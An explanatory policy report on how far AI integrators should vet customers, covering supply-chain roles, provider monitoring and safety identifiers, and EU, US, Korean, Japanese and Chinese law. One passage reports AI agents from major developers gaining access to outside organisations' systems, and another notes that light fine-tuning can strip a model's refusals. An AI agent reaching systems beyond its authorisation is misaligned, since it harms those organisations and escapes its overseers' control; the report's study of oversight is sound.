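# The safety duties of AI integrators: who should vet customers and uses

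## What an integrator is, and what it can see and control

An AI integrator is a firm that builds another company's AI model into its own product and supplies that product to others. The product may be an assistant that summarises meetings inside a video-call program, or a chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy. *Unpacking the AI Stack*, an article by the software trade association BSA, gives both examples and says that many integrators are small or medium-sized. Integrators stand between the companies that train models and the people who use them, a few of whom want help with fraud, break-ins or more serious crimes.

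How far should an integrator be responsible for vetting its customers? Vetting means checking a customer's identity, intended use or later conduct, and refusing or stopping service based on the findings. Other parties could also do it, including the company that made the model, the customer's own managers and the state. Each knows things the others do not, so it helps to begin with who is in the chain and what each can see.

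### The firms in the chain

The chain starts with the model provider, the company that develops a model and offers access to it, usually through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the provider's servers. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* sets out three roles. Developers design and produce AI, integrators put a developer's model into an application, and deployers use the application for their own purposes. In BSA's example, one company makes a model that can summarise text, another puts it into document-management software, and a third uses that software to search its own contracts. The third company is the integrator's business customer, and the end users are its staff or whoever else types the requests.

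Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, counts four roles because he lists the fine-tuner, a firm that trains an existing model further on its own examples, as a separate role. BSA treats such a firm as a kind of integrator. Teichmann separates it because a firm that changes a model enough may have made a new one, and may then have the legal duties of a model provider.

Sources define "deployer" differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the integrator, the firm in the middle, while in EU law a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The roles also overlap, since one large technology company may train a model, build products on it and use those products in its own offices.

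For vetting, the differences among the firms in the middle matter more than the labels:

- Some integrators only call an API. They leave the model as it is and surround it with their own instructions, data and filters. Cursor's *Regions and model availability* describes a coding tool of this kind, which offers models from several providers and hides a model from users in regions that its provider does not serve. Here the integrator's software applies a limit that the provider has set.
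- Others modify the model. They know what they changed, and often nobody else does. The provider's safety tests then describe a model that is no longer quite the one on sale.
- Resellers pass on access with little or no product of their own. OpenRouter, for example, gives its customers access to many companies' models through one account.

A product limits what its buyers can do with the model, so the integrator can infer something about their purposes without asking. The maker of a refund chatbot has a fair idea of what its customers want the model for, but a reseller of bare model access has almost none.

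### A code-security assistant with 400 customers

A hypothetical firm sells a code-security assistant that reads a customer's source code, finds flaws an intruder could exploit, and proposes repairs. The assistant runs on a provider's API and has 400 business subscribers. One of them is a reseller, which sells the assistant to its own customers.

The provider sees only the code-security firm's account. It knows the firm's name and how it pays, and it receives the requests of all 400 businesses as that one firm's traffic. The firm sees the names of the 400 businesses but not the reseller's buyers, whose activity appears, if at all, under the reseller's name. The reseller knows who those buyers are if it has checked.

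The product is a deliberately hard case. A list of flaws in software helps an intruder as much as it helps an owner who wants to fix them. Requests to find the flaws may read the same from either, because they can be told apart only by who is asking and who owns the code, and the request need not include those facts.

### Three tasks

Vetting consists of three tasks, which fall at different times and call for different information.

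One step is to establish the customer's identity before the sale, as banks do. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is before it opens an account and to keep that information up to date while it serves the customer. A bank typically collects identity documents or company papers, asks what the account is for, and looks into payments that do not fit the answer.

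A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if someone else's name is on its papers. A seller that checks only the registered name can therefore approve a company whose beneficial owner it would have turned away.

Another task is to establish the intended use before the sale. The closest precedent is the end-use control in export law, a rule that depends on what the buyer will do with an item as well as on what the item is. Under the UK government's *Military end-use controls* (2026), an exporter may need a licence even for goods that aren't on any control list, for instance if it knows that the buyer will build them into military equipment in an embargoed country.

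AI companies already ask about purpose, though lightly. Anthropic requires first-time customers on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many companies' models, to describe their plans. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the customer gives its company name, website and industry, says whether its users will be inside or outside the company, and describes its use cases in up to 8,192 characters. Amazon then grants access immediately, before anyone can weigh the answers, and customers who come in through one particular technical route need not fill in the form at all. For its separate US government cloud, Amazon's instructions do allow for access to be granted or denied based on the answers. Usually, though, the form only creates a record, which may be useful later, and doesn't stop anyone willing to write a plausible paragraph. It also covers only the firm that signs up, so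 the code-security firm would complete it once on behalf of 400 businesses whose purposes it may never have asked about.

A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer will use a model for, and some providers treat identity and purpose separately. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that verifying a customer's identity does not by itself give the customer access to the company's specialist cybersecurity models.

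The remaining task is to watch what customers do after the sale. It is the only one of the three that never finishes, and the only one that can catch an honest customer who turns dishonest or a thief who has taken over an honest customer's account. OpenAI runs automated classifiers over requests to GPT-5 and sorts them by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block a single end user.

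### Who sees what

A provider normally cannot tell apart the end users behind an integrator's account, so it cannot block just one of them. The industry's solution is the safety identifier, a string that the integrator attaches to each request to represent one end user. OpenAI asks integrators to create the string by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a way to send these identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI recommends them for GPT-5 but does not require them.

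In the code-security example, whether the firm sends identifiers affects who loses the service when someone misuses it. Suppose one of the reseller's buyers starts using the assistant against other people's software, and the provider applies OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models. If the firm has sent no identifiers, the provider may suspend the firm's whole organisation, and 400 businesses would lose the service because of a buyer that neither the provider nor the firm has heard of. If the firm has sent an identifier for each end user, the provider may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

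The provider still does not know who the user is. It can tell the firm which identifier was attached to a violation, and the firm can match that identifier to the reseller's account, but only the reseller can identify the user. If the firm gave the reseller one identifier for all its buyers, blocking it cuts them all off. OpenRouter similarly warns its customers that requests without a user identifier share one identity upstream, so one person's violation can affect the entire account.

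A block also depends on the integrator's sign-up process, since a blocked user may try to open a new account. OpenAI tells integrators to have controls that prevent this. It has to rely on them because it has only identifier strings for users, while the integrators have their names.

The table shows the usual position when the provider runs the model and the integrator runs the product, each on its own servers.

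| | Model provider | Integrator | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees** | | | |
| Customer's identity | The integrator's; for end users, at most a pseudonym | Direct buyers, but not a reseller's buyers | Its own staff and any buyers of its own |
| Stated purpose | The integrator's, if it asks | Each direct buyer's, if it asks | Its own |
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, though it may agree not to keep them | Yes, where they pass through its servers | Its own |
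| Wider context of use | Very little | Some, from the product and the contract | Most |
| Model's weaknesses | Most | What the provider discloses, plus its own tests and changes | Little |
| **Can do** | | | |
| Refuse | The integrator | Any direct buyer | Its own staff or buyers |
| Restrict | What the model will answer, for everyone or for one account | Features and limits, customer by customer | Who may use the product, and for what |
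| Cut off | The integrator's whole account, or one identifier | One customer or one user | One user |

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages itself. Reed and colleagues add that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know the failings, so no single actor has all the information. Commercial confidentiality helps to keep these gaps in place. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, finds that people who use AI services, whether or not they pay for them, often have a limited view of what happens upstream. Parties upstream have a similarly limited view of what happens downstream. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness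 Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that, when it is unclear who is using a model and in what field, it is hard to tell whether a harm came from the model, from a later change to it or from misuse. That paper is about discrimination, but the same difficulty arises with a break-in.

One cell of the table is open to dispute. BSA holds that integrators usually lack direct insight into how deployers later use their systems. This is true of software that the customer runs on its own machines, and of whatever the customer does with an answer outside the product. It is much less true of a product that the integrator hosts, because the prompts pass through the integrator's servers on their way to the provider. Whether the integrator looks at them depends on its contracts, privacy law and how much it is willing to spend. The code-security firm, for example, could notice that one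 customer has submitted code from thirty unrelated companies, but it may have promised its customers not to look at what they submit.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, change the entries in the table more than any contract does. If the code-security firm ran such a model on its own machines, the provider would see no prompts and couldn't cut off anyone's access. Either the integrator would take over everything in the provider's column that concerns conduct, or no one would.

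### Who can act

Providers do use their power over integrators. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker whose AI teddy bear ran on its technology. According to NPR's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), the consumer group PIRG had reported that the bear told minors how to find and light matches, and that it discussed sexual matters at length when researchers prompted it. OpenAI told NPR that it monitors developers and enforces its rules on all of them, but the suspension followed a report from outside testers. The case is evidence that a provider can stop an integrator, but weak evidence that it can find one bad customer among an integrator's good ones, because the fault lay in the integrator's product and no customer had misused it.

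Suspension is a blunt tool for that purpose because it affects the whole account, but it is still a powerful threat. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that an application built around one model can be costly to move to another. An integrator therefore has reason to do what its provider asks, regardless of what the law requires.

The integrator's own tools are more precise. It can turn away one applicant, switch off one feature for one customer, or close one account and leave the other 399 alone. But it can't control a reseller's customers in the same way. The British export guidance gives an example of this problem, in which underwater survey equipment goes to a distributor in a country under no embargo, but the distributor has a trading partnership with the navy of an embargoed country. The exporter's direct customer may look respectable, but the risk lies in who that customer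 sells to.

### Which task belongs to the integrator

Teichmann proposes four tests for dividing duties along the chain: control over the system, the ability to foresee harm, benefit from the sale, and the capability to address the harm. He applies them to the duties of the EU's AI Act in general, where they mostly point to the same party, but for vetting they point to different ones.

The code-security firm profits from every subscription, can foresee that its product will attract intruders as well as owners, and controls who gets an account. These are reasons to make it responsible for checking customers' identities, and perhaps for asking their purpose. But it may be less able than the provider to do some of this work. Reed and colleagues describe the firms in the middle as often smaller and less technically able than developers, and a firm with a dozen employees may have nobody who can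 judge a company's ownership papers or tell a suspicious pattern of requests from a busy week. The provider has classifiers and specialists and sees traffic from many integrators at once, but it does not know the customers' names. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and knowledge of the customer could help correct such mistakes.

Whether integrators should vet their customers is therefore three questions, because the law could separately require them to check a customer's identity before the sale, check the intended use before the sale, and monitor conduct afterwards. Legislators could require the code-security firm to establish who its 400 customers are and leave monitoring their conduct to the provider, or do the reverse. They could also require the firm to do all three tasks or none. They would have to decide separately whether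 any duty extends to the reseller's own customers.

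## What AI law now requires of integrators

Chinese law requires many integrators to find out who their users are and to act when those users break the law. The EU, several American states, South Korea and Japan also have rules for firms that build on other companies' models, but almost none of those rules concern the customer. They mostly protect people affected by an AI system, such as a job applicant whose CV it sorts or a viewer who may not know that a video is fake. An integrator can comply with nearly all of them without learning its customers' real names.

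### Who is who in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most detailed of these laws. The EU amended it in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. A downstream provider is a firm whose AI system has an AI model built into it, either its own or another company's.

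Under EU law, an integrator is therefore the provider of its AI system but not of the model inside it. It is a deployer only of the AI that it uses itself. The code-security firm is a provider, and its 400 business subscribers are deployers. Its reseller is a distributor, the Act's term for a firm that makes a system available without being its provider or importer.

The Commission's guidelines separate the duties for models from those for systems. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, when an integrator builds a model into a system for the EU market, the model's developer keeps the model duties and the integrator takes on the system duties. But if the developer has expressly excluded the EU market and the integrator brings the model there anyway, the integrator is responsible for the model as well.

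A system provider's duties depend on what its system is for. The Act bans nine practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter disclosure duties on chatbots and on generators of text, images and sound, and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

### When a firm becomes responsible for a high-risk system

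The heaviest duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Recital 40, the EU postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the cut-off date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it leaves the design unchanged.

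Article 25 sets out three events that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or any other firm into the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties:

- The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk.

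A firm that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider is no longer responsible for that version, but it must still help the new provider. Under a list that the omnibus added, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

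All this depends on a system's purpose, and the Act relies on the provider's own description of it. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider describes this use once, for the product as a whole, and doesn't have to ask buyers how they plan to use it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to be evasive in that description. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a high-risk use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promotes that use.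 An integrator that wants to avoid the high-risk class therefore has to be careful about what it tells its customers, but the draft does not require it to find out how they use the system.

The draft is not binding, and it leaves the details of Article 25 to separate guidelines. A June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, described the guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification as still in development. Until they appear, firms have to judge for themselves when a customised product has become a new one.

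### What the integrator's customer must do

Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under Article 26. The table lists them in order, with the person or thing each one concerns.

| The deployer must | What or whom the duty concerns |
|---|---|
| Use the system as the provider's instructions direct | Its own conduct |
| Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Its own staff |
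| Make sure that input data are relevant and representative, so far as it controls them | The data |
| Monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities | The system |
| Report a serious incident to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | The system |
| Keep automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months | The system |
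| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Workers |
| If it is a public authority, register its use, and not use an unregistered system | The deployer and its supplier |
| Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment | People whose data it processes |
| Get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority before, or within 48 hours of, a targeted search for a suspect in recorded biometric data | Suspects |
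| Tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to | Those people |
| Cooperate with the authorities | The authorities |

None of these duties amounts to a check on a customer. The monitoring duty sounds closest, but a deployer carries it out on the basis of the instructions for use, and must stop when use in line with those instructions may create a risk. Legislators wrote it to catch products that fail when people use them in good faith, so it does little about a user who deliberately ignores the instructions.

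Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

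The law requires some customers to write down what they will do with an AI product and to tell the regulator. They don't have to tell the integrator, which has no duty to see the document or to refuse a customer whose answers look bad.

### Most checks look up the supply chain

The Act requires firms to do a good deal of due diligence on their suppliers. An importer of a high-risk system must verify that the provider has completed the conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. A distributor must check for the CE marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. If the code-security assistant were high-risk, its reseller would have to inspect the firm's paperwork but would not have to check who its own buyers were.

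Providers of high-risk systems come a little closer to watching their customers. They must run a "post-market monitoring system", collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their products to see whether anything needs correcting. They must also keep the logs that they control, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't conform to the rules. An integrator that does this conscientiously might well notice a customer doing something alarming, but its legal task is to find defective products. The Act also requires little information about users in the logs. Article 12 requires them to identify particular people on the user's side only for remote biometric identification, where they must identify the staff who verified a match.

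The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect a trader's contact details, proof of identity and payment account details before the trader can sell to consumers. The AI Act does not require integrators to run similar checks on their customers. Since EU legislators have written such a rule elsewhere, the omission looks more like a choice about the AI Act's purpose than an oversight.

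### What integrators already owe in the EU

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, unless the tool only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marking. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

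For example, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and target advertising at them must put up a prominent notice, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The firm that sold the shop the software doesn't have to ask why the shop wants to know how its customers feel.

Article 53 of the Act requires model providers to give integrators documentation that explains what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include any acceptable use policy. An integrator may therefore learn from this documentation what its customers are not allowed to do, but the duty to enforce those limits comes from its contract with the model provider, not from Article 53. An integrator that builds on an open-weight model under a free and open-source licence may not receive even this documentation, because the Act exempts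 such models from the requirement unless they carry systemic risk.

One newer duty does cover customers' conduct. The omnibus banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) says the ban starts on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for making such material. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly make the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse.

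An integrator with an image tool will sometimes have to deal with a particular user to correct misuse. Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation lists usage restrictions, abuse detection and complaint channels as possible safeguards. For providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a website, it also lists ways to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. This resembles the monitoring banks do after opening an account, and it falls directly on the integrator as the system's provider.

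The duty is narrow, though. It covers two kinds of content, and an integrator might meet much of it with a filter that blocks the same images for everyone, without recording who asked for them. For a system meant to produce lawful intimate images, the recital also calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. This checks whether a use is legitimate, but it concerns the person shown more than the customer. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material, so a business that bought a badly protected tool for ordinary work has not broken it.

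### When an integrator changes the model

An integrator that trains a model further may become a model provider too. The European Commission's test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses computing power as a proxy, and its *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the amount used to train the original model.

Developers often keep that figure secret. An integrator that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it may use a fallback threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is one-third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². An integrator that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's obligations only for its own modification,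 according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

Few integrators will come near the one-third threshold. When a firm retrains all of a model's parameters, the computing power it needs is roughly proportional to the amount of text it trains on. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the code-security firm adds a billion tokens of flawed and repaired code, the firm uses about one fifteen-thousandth of the original computing power. It would have to train on 5,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

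For vetting, the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of risk. A small amount of training can remove many of the refusals a developer built into its model, or make the model much better at one dangerous task. An integrator could do either without taking on a model provider's duties, and its customers would then be using a more dangerous model that those rules don't require anyone to reassess.

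### Who has enforced the Act since August 2026

The Commission has concentrated on model providers, and it gained its main powers over them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it could evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

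The pressure followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Legal experts disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents. By late November, as Uuk noted, the Commission had asked both companies for more details. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has also drafted procedural rules that would let each of six investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years.

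EU enforcement therefore now covers monitoring of use, but through the duties of companies whose models carry systemic risk. Those companies must assess and reduce their models' risks. They can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. If a model provider adopts that measure, it will vet the integrator, which may have to vet its own customers to keep its access. The Act does not itself impose this duty on the integrator, but it would be the reason the provider's contract did.

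None of these steps targeted an integrator. The division of powers also makes early action against integrators less likely. The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office exclusive power over AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as their model, with some exceptions, and over AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Most integrators build on someone else's model, so they answer to national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025.

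The AI Office has opened a channel where integrators can report a model provider they think is falling short. The channel does not require integrators to report anything about their own customers.

### The code-security firm under EU law

Suppose the code-security firm and all its customers are in the EU. Its assistant is not high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. In December 2026 the firm must help its staff understand AI and make sure users know they are dealing with AI. It may also have to mark the text its assistant generates, depending on whether a proposed repair substantially alters the customer's code. The reseller has no duties as a distributor, because those apply only to high-risk systems.

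Now one of the reseller's buyers uses the assistant to find a way into a hospital's computers. The buyer has very probably committed a crime. But the firm has not breached the AI Act by selling to the reseller, failing to ask what the reseller's buyers wanted, or failing to notice the misuse. If the break-in disrupts the hospital badly enough, it counts as a serious incident under the Act, but providers have to report such incidents only for high-risk systems. The firm could be criminally liable if it knowingly helped, and the EU's new product liability rules may give some victims a claim, but neither creates a duty to vet.

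By contrast, a subscriber might use the same assistant to score its own programmers and decide whom to promote. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, so by changing the assistant's purpose, the subscriber may become the provider of a high-risk system, with risk management, documentation and registration duties from December 2027. The AI Act would require far more of this employer than of the firm whose product helped the intruder. That makes sense for a law aimed at unfair decisions and unsafe products rather than at misuse by customers.

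### American states regulate decisions and conversations

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad AI law in the United States. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review.

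In both versions, the developer gives the deployer documentation about its system, and the deployer informs the person whose application it is deciding. The replacement changes a good deal for job applicants and lenders, but neither version requires the developer to check who the deployer is or whether its stated purpose is true.

Other states regulate particular uses. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and forbids uses that result in discrimination. Texas forbids firms from developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, among other things. An integrator that sells an ordinary product to a customer with criminal plans doesn't have that intent, so the Texas law gives it little reason to investigate the customer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most advanced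 models, and address severe risks from those models.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer to requiring monitoring. Since January 2026, operators have needed a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. They must also give extra protections to users they know are minors. Many operators are integrators, and they can't follow the protocol without paying some attention to what users write. But this attention is meant to help the user, and the law does not require operators to look for users who want to harm someone else.

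Attempts at a federal override have so far been indirect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to use federal funding as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Uuk mentions that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which probably makes a sweeping override less likely in the near future. Even a successful override would remove few rules on customer checks, because the state laws contain few.

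### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It distinguishes firms that develop AI from firms that use a developer's AI to offer products and services, and most integrators are in the second group. They must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on what the law calls high-impact AI, which covers fields such as health care, hiring and lending. They must also label generated content. A firm must determine whether its system is high-impact, and if so, it needs plans for managing risk, explaining results, protecting users and keeping people in charge.

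None of this requires a seller to verify users or ask for their plans. The law adds a duty to manage risks and respond to safety incidents for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, but few integrators have trained one. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so the law had little practical force in 2026 even where it clearly applied.

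Japan relies on guidance, chiefly its AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024. The guidelines describe the roles of AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. An integrator is an AI provider because it builds AI into a product or service for others. The guidelines advise providers to explain the proper use of their systems and to check from time to time that people are using them for appropriate purposes.

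That last piece of advice is closer to vetting than anything in the EU's rules for ordinary systems, and it would cover the code-security firm. But the guidelines carry no penalties, and neither does Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. A firm that never looks at what its customers do isn't breaking an AI law, though it may be ignoring good advice.

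### China requires identity checks and monitoring

The Provisions on Deep Synthesis are one of the two sets of Chinese rules that matter most. They took effect in January 2023 and cover internet services that use algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio or video. Article 9 requires service providers to verify users' real identities, for which they can use a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's unified social credit code or the state's online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish information through the service.

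Article 10 requires the provider to review what users put in and what the service produces, by technical means or by hand, and to keep network logs. When the provider finds unlawful content, it must deal with the content, keep a record and report to the authorities. It must also act against the user responsible, with measures that range from a warning to closing the account.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, also cover users' activities. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal acts must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service, then keep records and report to the authorities. Article 22 defines providers to include those that offer generative AI through an API. The duty therefore applies to integrators even when another company runs the model, and to model companies even when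 they deal only with other businesses, so both may be providers for a single request.

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. It can be arguable whether a specialist tool for businesses counts as a service for the public. A code-security firm that lets any company subscribe online is more likely to be covered than one that builds a private tool for a single bank.

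If the rules do cover the firm, it has to do much more in China than in the EU. It must verify its 400 subscribers, most simply through their social credit codes. It must also review inputs and outputs, and if it finds a subscriber using the assistant to break into other people's systems, it must intervene and report. If the reseller runs the service for its own buyers, it is probably a service provider too and would have to verify them. So the law can cover buyers whom the code-security firm cannot see, because it makes each firm in the chain responsible for its own users.

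Even so, this falls short of what a bank does. A social credit code identifies a registered company but not its beneficial owner, and the firm does not have to ask subscribers why they want the assistant. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires the firm to publish the kinds of users, situations and purposes its service is meant for. As in the EU, this is the seller's description of its own product. The closest requirement to asking about use is in China's labelling rules of September 2025, which let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks. The provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement, and must then keep logs of the recipient for at least six months.

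The unlawful content that Chinese providers must look for includes political speech that the state forbids, so identity checks and prompt reviews expose government critics as well as burglars. Few supporters of customer checks elsewhere would want to expose such critics. Article 11 of the Interim Measures bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user. This protects users against careless or greedy companies, but much less against the state, to which those companies must report. China shows that a legislature can apply identity checks and monitoring to both integrators and model providers. It is weaker evidence that a democracy could copy the rules without also changing what providers must look for.

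The table sets each law against the three vetting tasks, as they apply to an integrator.

| Law | Identify the customer | Ask about intended use | Watch conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties in force in December 2026 | No | No; the integrator declares the product's purpose | Only as part of preventing and correcting the generation of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
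| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; public authorities register their own use | No; some deployers describe their use to a regulator | The system's performance and incidents, not the customer as such |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | No; extra duties apply to known minors | No | For signs of suicidal thoughts |
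| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | No; the firm classifies its own system | No, except risk and incident management for very large systems |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (voluntary) | No | No | Advises periodic checks that use is appropriate |
| China's deep synthesis and generative AI rules | Yes, for services they cover | No; the provider publishes the intended uses | Yes, with duties to intervene and report |

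## The case for contracts and liability instead of vetting duties

The software industry would leave the law much as it is. BSA's two papers on integrators, from 2025 and June 2026, do not discuss customer checks, but they defend the principle that a company's legal duties should fit its role in the chain, which counts against requiring such checks. A firm can't carry out a duty that depends on information it doesn't have, and the public is better protected when the company best placed to spot a problem has to deal with it. BSA thinks the deployer is usually best placed to spot problems in later use, because it can see whether people are using a system as intended, review its outputs and hear complaints.

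The argument is strong when applied to vetting. If the code-security firm asks new subscribers what they plan to do with the assistant, honest subscribers and intruders will both say they want to check their own software. A legal duty to ask would produce 400 similar answers, and a firm with a dozen employees would have to file them and take the blame when one proved false. BSA argues that rules suited to integrators' role let these firms, which are often small, keep adding AI features.

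BSA also has a precedent in privacy laws, which distinguish a controller, which decides how and why to process personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A payroll company, as a processor, does not have to investigate why its client employs people. But the precedent only partly supports BSA, because the EU's data protection regulation requires a processor to tell the controller immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks the law.

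BSA still wants integrators to tell the next company in the chain how they have changed a model, handle data responsibly and keep their systems secure. Its members would bear the cost of any further duties, which is a reason to test its argument but not to dismiss it. If no statute requires integrators to vet their customers, contracts and the fear of being sued have to give them a reason to do it.

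### What the contracts require

OpenAI used to vet integrators itself. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers submitted their applications for "App Review" and waited for approval. OpenAI stopped making them wait in October 2022. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations both automatically and manually.

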